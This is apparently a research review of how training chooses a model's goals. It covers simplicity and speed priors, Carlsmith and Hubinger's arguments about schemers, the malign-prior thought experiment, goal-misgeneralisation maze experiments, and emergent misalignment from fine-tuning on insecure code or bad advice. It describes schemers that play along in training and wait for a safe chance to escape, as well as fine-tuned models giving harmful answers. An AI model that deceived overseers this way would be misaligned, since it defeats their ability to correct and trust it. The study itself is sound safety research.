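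The hydrogen prediction concerns models that would behave well in training whatever they wanted, so small game-playing agents can't test it. The CoinRun agent's goal of running to the end of the level was closely tied to its training, but this doesn't count against the prediction, because that agent couldn't scheme. An agent that doesn't understand its own training earns reward only if its goal leads directly to rewarded behaviour, so its goal must have some connection to the task.

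The prediction also depends on training always finding the shortest goal. Suppose instead that training picks a goal k bits long with probability proportional to 2^(−k). If hydrogen takes 5 bits and each of 500 other long-term goals takes 10, hydrogen is 32 times as likely as any one of the others, but together they are about 16 times as likely as hydrogen. The result would be a fairly simple goal picked largely by chance, and different seeds would usually give different goals.

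Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the motive for scheming. Training would keep replacing goals with simpler ones, so good behaviour would protect a model's goal only if that goal were already the simplest. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that a model might still behave well on the chance that its goal is the one training selects. Carlsmith answers that a model would have no reason to expect this if it could tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

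### Leaving the goal unspecified

Byrnes's argument that random goals take no bits to specify is also a reply to the idea that simplicity leads to one simple goal. A short program can have a random goal if it uses whatever is left in the computer's memory as its goal.

If specifying a goal takes 50 bits, any particular goal has a complexity penalty of 50 bits. But there are 2⁵⁰ possible goals, each with a share of 2⁻⁵⁰, so their shares add up to 1 and the set as a whole has no penalty. Byrnes concludes that counting goals and measuring simplicity are two ways of describing the same calculation.

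This holds for a learner that samples programs in proportion to their share, but not for one that looks for the shortest description of everything a model would ever do. Schemers with different random goals behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so a full description of any one of them has to include its goal. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of the statement "training selects a schemer" with the simplicity of a particular schemer.

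It is also unclear what the leftover memory would be in a neural network, though the nearest equivalent is probably the random starting weights. For them to supply a goal, training would have to build a capable planner around some of these weights while leaving them close to their random values, and those values would have to amount to a coherent goal. Every number in a numbered list corresponds to some concept, but a random set of weights might not correspond to any, leaving the model with no goal to scheme for. The starting weights would also affect behaviour early in training, before the model could scheme, so training would probably change them.

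### Simple for a program but not for a person

A goal can be short in English because the listener supplies most of the meaning. "Be kind" is two words, but a program that could recognise kindness in unfamiliar situations would be very long. Conversely, a short program can fill a grid with an intricate pattern by applying one rule repeatedly. "Arrange all matter in this pattern" would be a short goal for a machine that can run the program, but few people would call it simple.

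How simple a goal is also depends on what the learner already knows. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems simpler to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered far more to our ancestors. For a model built on physics, "hydrogen" might be simpler. A language model learns from human writing, so human concepts may be the simplest for it to pursue. This is only partly reassuring, because those concepts would include power and status as well as honesty and helpfulness.

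In a discussion of agents that search for plans, one commenter pointed out that simplicity applies to the whole agent, not just its goal. The shortest program that behaves well in training might have a goal that looks more complicated to us than the intended one, if that goal makes the rest of the program shorter. It might also have no separate goal. Another participant objected that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, which need not have short descriptions. The results on minimum-norm solutions support this for simple models, but nobody has worked out which goals a small norm would favour.

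### Whether simplicity helps alignment

Belrose has written that "if anything the simplicity prior seems like good news for alignment". She thinks a model has really learned a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, which makes learning a goal a kind of generalisation. Networks generalise well partly because they favour simple functions. By "simple" she means roughly smooth and slowly changing, and she and Pope also cite the preference for such functions in arguing against scheming. She sees no reason to expect this preference to produce deception.

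Hubinger disagrees. He says nearly all his hope for the biases of neural networks comes from how they differ from a true simplicity prior. Belrose replies that she never meant a true simplicity prior, and would be shocked if the simplicity of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

The two measures can give opposite results. The rule "answer yes if the number of ones in the input is even" is a very short program, but changing any single digit flips the answer, so it is about as far from smooth as a function can be. A gentle curve through thousands of arbitrary points is smooth but needs a long description. Like the even-number rule, "behave well until there is a safe chance to stop" is short to state but requires a sudden change of behaviour. This makes schemers more likely if networks favour short programs and less likely if they favour smooth functions. So Belrose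 and Hubinger may both be right about the kind of simplicity they have in mind.

Others think that simplicity has little to do with whether a model's goals match human values. A bias towards general solutions could help or harm. A less general system may partly memorise how to behave in familiar situations and then go wrong in unfamiliar ones, but a more general system may find harmful shortcuts that a narrower one would miss, such as starting a war to raise the value of its shares. Both effects are plausible, and neither depends on whether the intended goal is the simplest.

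### The malign prior argument

Hubinger distrusts a true simplicity prior partly because of a thought experiment about the *Solomonoff prior*. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains that this prior includes every program that produces an output, with more weight on shorter programs. Predicting a sequence means keeping the programs that have matched it so far and combining their predictions by weight.

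Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that these predictions might be *malign*. The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise long running times, so the simplest program that fits the data could be one that states the laws of a simple universe and simulates it for billions of years. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and realise that someone is using the program's output to make predictions. They could then predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, and give a false prediction when it served their purposes.

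Critics reply that malign programs lose their influence on the Solomonoff prior's predictions in the long run, because the total number of wrong predictions is limited for any sequence that a program can compute. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* cites this limit. But the limit depends on a Kolmogorov complexity that nobody can compute, and one of the errors it allows could still come at a critical moment.

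In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes another objection, which he used to find convincing. If the best available reasoning implies that we may be in a simulation whose creators will interfere, then we should expect interference too, and the prior's prediction of it is not a mistake. He has since partly changed his mind. A further dispute, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is whether the simulated beings could understand the prior well enough to control it with less computing power than using the prior takes. One reply is that they would need a more efficient method than the system they exploit, but that such differences in efficiency are common.

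This argument has little direct bearing on neural networks. No real machine can run every program for an unlimited time, and a network does far too little computation for each output to simulate the evolution of intelligent life. Carlsmith doubts that arguments from unlimited search deserve much weight, if any. The thought experiment does show that a preference for short programs isn't safe in itself, because a short program can do a lot of unintended reasoning if it runs for long enough.

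### Speed

A *speed prior* penalises long computation, and schemers do worse on it because they have extra work to do. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to escape. He compares this to planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and regularly set traps. If the schemer also sabotages its developers' work, it has to hide the sabotage.

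To compare this extra computation with the parameters a simpler goal would save, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1 per cent of the available computation. His upper estimate for the saving was a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore thinks schemers' disadvantage in speed probably outweighs their advantage in simplicity, though he calls the calculation hazy.

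The two percentages refer to different resources, so the comparison needs an exchange rate. One simple speed prior gives a program of k bits that runs for t steps a weight of

2^(−k) / t

Doubling the running time then adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. Increasing it by 0.1 per cent adds only about 0.0014 bits, so the prior would favour a schemer if its goal were even one bit shorter. But if those ten steps make the model slightly worse at its task, they raise the training loss, and over a large training set a minute difference in loss can add up to a penalty of far more than 50 bits. Under this prior, whether scheming lowers reward at all matters more than how long it takes.

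Carlsmith also considers another reason schemers might do worse at their tasks, though he doesn't put much weight on it. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will be paid at the end. The one who loves it may develop better habits and a better feel for the work. If AI systems are similar, training would favour a model that cares about the task itself.

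Hubinger agrees that pressure for speed makes schemers less likely but doubts that developers can make much use of it. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. Models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. He treats the smallest model that fits as the one a speed prior would choose, and concludes that strong pressure for speed makes models generalise badly. But the smallest model also has the fewest parameters, so the result could equally be evidence that strong pressure for parameter simplicity makes models generalise badly.

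Hubinger also discusses rewarding a model for using as little reasoning as possible on each input. This would remove the incentive to scheme on easy inputs, but the model might still scheme on hard ones, which require long reasoning anyway. Carlsmith's estimate was for a model that makes a single pass through its layers, and he was unsure how to apply it to models that can keep notes, as current ones do, or reuse earlier conclusions. He thinks the effects of both speed and simplicity could easily be negligible, since they may matter less than how much reasoning developers let a model write out or how early they stop training.

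## Experiments in which several goals fit the training equally well

Experiments with small agents show which goal an agent learns when several would earn the same reward, though they can't settle the dispute over schemers. Researchers build a task in which two cues or goals always go together, train an agent until it does well, and then separate the two to see which one it follows.

### Two cues for one label

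Experimenters first tried this design on classifiers. Recently, for example, Dragutinović and colleagues used digit pictures with one bright pixel to compare SGD with Muon.

The two-weight equation shows how a network can neglect a good cue. Its inputs, 1 and 2, can represent a faint cue and a strong cue that always appear together, with 5 as the right answer. Either cue alone would fit the data if it had the right weight. Gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2), where the error is zero and learning stops. The faint cue then contributes 1 to the answer and the strong cue contributes 4, so if the strong cue later disappears, the model returns 1 instead of 5.

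Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) use the term *gradient starvation* for the general effect, in which features that are easy to learn dominate the updates and suppress the learning of others. It is hard to tell in advance which features will be easy to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) cites studies from 2017 and 2018 in which image networks sorted objects by shape more than by colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) cites a 2021 study of shortcut cues for the argument that colour could be expected to win, because it is already in the pixel values while a network has to learn to recognise shapes. Experiments on agents have since produced both preferences.

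### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the CoinRun agent on many varied levels in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

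An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so the share of coins collected is a poor measure of its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental collisions by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

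Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made misgeneralisation much rarer, and more random placement helped further. But a little variation was not always enough. In a maze where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

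Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which was trained with an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible there made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed the critic would have stayed just before the wall, where the estimate was highest, but the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour well, but the critic, the part that looks most like a stored goal, valued the end of the level. This supports Belrose and Pope's doubts about a goal slot, at least for this agent.

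### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to seek the colour instead of the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in a simpler maze, which cut the time for one training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents. In a first set of 100, which differed only in their random seeds, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line.

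The proposed explanation is that the agents receive a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the red channel cannot see a green line, so the yellow gem is its obvious target. An agent that uses the green channel can see both objects and may go for the line, as if it had learned shape. Both channels work equally well in training, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

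The researchers tested this by training 100 new agents on a plain black background and letting them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their choice between the lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent didn't fit the pattern because it preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

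Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed this result.

### Training on one goal and then another

In most of these experiments, an agent is trained on a single task, but developers train large models in several stages. Brown and Young therefore studied how earlier goals affect later ones. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, giving 12 combinations.

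Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents, or 108 in total. (Blue second goals would have largely duplicated the red ones, since red and blue each use one channel.) For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran through 100 mazes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

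Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests, since each training maze had only one goal object. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in the Elo system for chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads B by 200 points, the agent should pick A over B about 76 per cent of the time. If B also leads C by 200, A leads C by 400, and the agent should pick A over C about 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, identifying the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of cases, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 298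 agents, including 190 whose training mazes also contained a second, worthless object.

The agents' preferences depended on more than their training goals. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' maze. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

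Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, but the agent developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone.

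### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

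p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training changes the ten numbers by gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, on

J = p + τ × h(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when p is one half, and τ sets how much weight it gets. Without the second term, v would grow for ever instead of stopping at 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698 gives a final v of 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal.

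The model also has a *saliency matrix*, which determines how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. If we ignore the effects between features and start every value at zero, training on an object divides the value of 1.43 between its colour and its shape in proportion to their learning rates. The fitted rates are 4.52 for red, 8.88 for crosses and 3.50 for diamonds. This simplified version gives the following values:

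| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

An agent trained on the red diamond already gives red a value of 0.81, so a red cross starts at 0.81 and its value has to rise by only 0.63. The cross shape gets about two thirds of that rise, or 0.41, instead of the 0.95 it would get from scratch. The same effect occurred in the two-cue example, where learning stopped once the cues together gave the right answer. The diamond shape keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage. The table shows why order matters when two goals share a feature. If they share none, each stage changes different values and the order makes no difference, which is close to what Brown and Young observed.

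On training sequences not used to fit the full model, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the observed choices was 0.153 (lower is more accurate), compared with 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last goal scored 0.207. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 0.155, so the order of training explains very little of the overall variation, although it clearly affects some pairs of goals.

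The model also did fairly well on types of training it had never seen. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two, with a divergence of 0.185. On the data used for fitting, the model identified the preferred object 87.7 per cent of the time, or 79.0 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

However, these results all come from one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents suggest that another seed could sometimes have led to quite different preferences, which the model could not have predicted.

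### How much evidence it takes to rule out a proxy goal

Training often includes some situations where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* about when such training can still produce an agent with the proxy goal.

Suppose rewards in each level range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's true reward. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, this agent counts as successfully trained.

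The loss after training can be much larger. If a share β of the new levels separate the goals, and an agent pursuing the proxy loses more than C in each of them, its average loss is more than β × C. With α at 1 per cent, ε at 2 per cent, β at 90 per cent and C at 0.5, an agent could lose no more than 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards. Like Friedl and colleagues' result, the theorem shows only that such an agent could pass training, not how likely training is to produce it.

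Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for *minimax regret* instead. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's reward in a level and the best possible reward in that level. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to do better in them. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best average reward on any mix of levels. This holds because an ideal agent that can see which level it is in has no regret anywhere. The guarantee requires that the adversary can find or create the levels that matter, and that the reward in them is correct.

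The experiments tested ordinary and regret-based training in three types of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal was to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent collected keys and earned reward for opening chests with them, and the proxy goal was to collect every key. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent with the proxy goal does well in those levels but wastes time in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

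With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1 per cent of levels separated the two. The most advanced method also created new levels by editing old ones. When it was given the true maximum reward for each level, it was robust in all three mazes at every positive share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate that maximum from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze, because the agent's experience rarely showed how much reward was available.

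In ordinary training, agents learned to go for the corner even though doing so earned slightly less reward. If 5 per cent of the levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that goes for the corner loses up to 5 per cent of the available reward. In the free energy formula, even a small difference like this outweighs simplicity once there is enough data, so either these agents had too little experience or the formula does not accurately describe their training. In the dish maze, substantially longer training made ordinary agents only slightly more robust.

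### From simple behaviour to more complex behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose goal became more complex during training. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it moved at random, and usually ten trees were standing. As it learned to chop, it cut down nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of its world, and for a long time it earned almost nothing. Later it learned to leave the trees alone when few were left, and in the end it chopped mainly when at least seven were standing.

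Chopping faster always earned the agent more reward until the trees ran out, so its experience up to then fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". It acted on the simpler goal, chopping as fast as possible, until that stopped working.

The 2022 post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* uses this agent and the CoinRun agent to suggest that training generally picks the simplest goal that fits. Its reasoning is a version of the padding argument, but the post offers this idea only as a guess and reports no test. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things is what matters, which would explain the tree-cutting agent's behavior equally well.

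Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide better evidence because they measured complexity. They extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret, and predicted that agents would move from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret. In their maze, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Then it reliably headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient, which measures complexity, rose.

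So the agent temporarily pursued something like the corner goal, even though the cheese was away from the corner in most episodes. It might have kept that goal if training had stopped earlier or if the cheese had been in the corner more often.

An agent's behavior can also fall between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. They trained it in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not switch entirely to shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

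### When an agent might learn to seek reward

A goal that fits every training task is to get reward itself. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model, asks when training would favour an agent that reasons about how its work will be graded over one that just learns what works in each task. In the model, the agent reasons about reward with probability p. It earns s on average when it does and l when it doesn't, so its expected reward is

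R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

If p is a logistic function of an underlying parameter, the slope of R with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p)(s − l). Training therefore makes reward-seeking more common if it earns more than the alternative, but only slowly while p is small. At p = 0.001, the slope is about a thousandth of s − l. Meanwhile, the ordinary skills get nearly all the practice and can catch up, at which point thinking about reward no longer earns more.

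Training on many different tasks can change the outcome. Suppose learning to reason about the grader in one task makes the agent more likely to do so in all the others, while ordinary skills work only in the task where the agent learned them. A thousand tasks could then reinforce reward-seeking up to a thousand times as much, while each ordinary skill improves no faster than before. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough different tasks, and it took more tasks when p started lower.

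This outcome depends on the post's assumptions, which include that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as other skills. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for acquiring skills. This could favour reward-seeking if reward-seeking replaces many separate skills, or count against it if reward-seeking works only in addition to them. General skills such as arithmetic also transfer between tasks, which would weaken reward-seeking's advantage. The post proposes experiments with language models to measure these quantities but reports none.

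Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similar toy model to show that the strategies an agent happens to try first can determine what it ends up learning. If that is right, two agents with the same tasks and rewards could learn different goals because they had different habits before reinforcement learning began.

### Which goals were easy to learn

The agents in these experiments pursued corners, keys, colours and shapes that had come with reward in training, rather than anything convoluted. They did not behave as if their goals had been drawn uniformly at random from all possible goals.

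The goal an agent learned depended on how easily its particular network could pick up a feature from its input, how much reward the feature had already brought, and what the agent had learned before. Training did not simply pick the goal with the shortest description. "Go to crosses" is no shorter than "go to diamonds", but crosses had a much stronger effect on Brown and Young's agents. Black is as simple as any colour, but it had little effect in mazes with black walls. Agents favoured colour in one set of mazes and shape in another, although the words for them are equally short in both. Langosco and colleagues suggest that some proxies also have an advantage because they give more frequent feedback. For instance, an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

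These goals may still be simple in Carlsmith's sense of parameter simplicity, since a feature that a network picks up easily may also take few parameters to encode. But nobody measured the parameter simplicity of the maze agents' goals independently of which goals they learned, so calling the learned goal the simplest adds little to the fact that the agents learned it.

### Why small agents may mislead

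The easy features in these experiments were mostly facts about images, such as colour channels and the shade of the walls. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many concepts from human writing, so quite different goals may be easy for it to learn. The maze results are a reason to expect its earlier training to matter, but they can't show which goals it will favour.

The experimenters also chose which goals to compare. Langosco and colleagues point out that other goals could explain the same behaviour, and they needed the permeable wall to tell "move right" from "move to the wall". Researchers can try nearly every combination of a few objects in a maze, but a capable agent in the real world could have goals that nobody thinks to tell apart.

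More varied training doesn't remove this problem. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels worked because the researchers knew that location was the likely proxy. An agent trained on thousands of different tasks is unlikely to learn "go right", but it may learn a proxy that holds in all those tasks, such as doing what evaluators approve of.

Greater ability could help or hurt, depending on the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more points, even though it could observe its rewards. A more capable agent might have worked out that the bot was wrong. It would then have stopped following the bot if its goal was to earn points, but kept going if its goal was to follow.

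## Experiments on what language models generalise from narrow training

The maze agents had to learn what a corner or a cross was, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing when its later training starts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what he would do to get it. A model that can do this for many characters already represents many aims, so further training may select among them instead of building a goal from nothing.

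In the two-weight equation with squared weights, the solution can depend heavily on the starting values. From equal and tiny starting values, training reached a solution that barely used the first input. But if earlier training has already raised the first weight to 1 and left the second at 0.0001, training on the same example ends at about (4.995, 0.0025), a solution that barely uses the second input. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses models of this type and finds that the relative scale of the initial weights strongly affects which solution fine-tuning prefers.

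### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises in which the user asked for ordinary help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight such questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

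Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Studies of this kind usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold used to exclude nonsense.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned on their tests. The educational control is more informative because its training answers had the same kind of flaws as those in the main experiment. But a well-meaning programmer might write insecure code for a class, and would not secretly add it to someone else's project.

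At least two solutions fit the original training data equally well: doing harm only when writing code, and doing harm generally. GPT-4o learned something closer to the general solution.

The effect also appears with other models and datasets, but its size varies a lot. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effects were strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom fine-tuned the open model Olmo-32B on insecure code, and its misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

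In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the test questions alone were not causing it. However, each model had only one run per dataset, so some of the differences in how the models misbehaved could be due to the random seed.

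Surface features of the training data also affect how a model generalises. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and a second round of risky advice barely affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, so its apparent resistance had come from the length of the answers.

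### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why language models trained on bad medical advice learn to give harmful answers on any subject (the general solution) instead of giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally otherwise (the narrow solution). This is the closest direct test of which solution a language model tends to learn when two fit the training data.

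They first had to show that the narrow solution was available at all, since a model might be unable to represent it. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not reliably produce it. They then added a penalty to the loss:

loss on bad medical advice + β × KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on subjects other than medicine, weighted by β. It penalises any change in behaviour outside medicine. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice but normal answers on other subjects, so the model could represent a solution that ordinary training had not found.

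They compared the two solutions in several forms. The simplest was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Others were small and larger LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank change to them. If the original model is θ₀ and the change points in direction d, the altered model is

θ₀ + s × d

where d has length 1 and s is the size of the change. Varying s makes it possible to compare the solutions at equal size. For a given size, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data. Soligo and colleagues call this efficiency.

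The two-weight equation shows why one solution might need a smaller change than another. Fitting it with only the first input takes a weight of 5, while using only the second takes a weight of 2.5. Similarly, if a pretrained model already has a stronger internal signal for harmful advice in general than for harmful medical advice, it can produce the bad answers with a smaller change by using the general signal.

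They also tested stability by adding random noise to each solution, and the loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow one. These two measurements correspond roughly to the preferences for small norm and for flat minima found in simpler models.

In a further test, they took a model with the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The model drifted back to general misalignment, giving harmful answers on other subjects even though the training data did not require them. This is stronger evidence than the difference in loss, because one would expect a solution trained under an extra constraint to fit the medical data somewhat less well.

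The loss comparison calls for some caution, because a KL penalty can make a solution look worse than it has to be. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies a related setting, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 29.6 per cent of the time. A strong KL penalty cut this to 3.6 per cent but also lowered accuracy on the training task from 99.9 to 87.6 per cent. A penalty aimed at the direction of the trait itself cut misalignment to 6.5 per cent without lowering accuracy. Nobody seems to have tried this targeted penalty on the medical comparison, where it might produce a narrow solution closer to the general one in efficiency.

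The general solution is simpler to describe in words, since "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". But the efficiency of each solution depends on what the model had already learned. Soligo and colleagues also found that adding the general solution changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than adding the narrow one did, which suggests that the general solution uses a distinction that was already important for predicting text. The narrow solution might be easier to learn for a model with a different training history. The comparison therefore supports Carlsmith's parameter simplicity, measured from the pretrained model, more than description length in a fixed language.

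### How general the general solution is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that the general solution has limits. They represented each of 822 test prompts by the activity it produced in the model before harmful fine-tuning, and measured its distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts close to the training data drew more harmful answers than distant ones. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, but the correlation was clear in many other layers too.

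Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one general solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found the same for advice datasets. In Olmo, for example, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. Models therefore seem able to become generally harmful through several internal solutions, and the training data affect which one a model learns.

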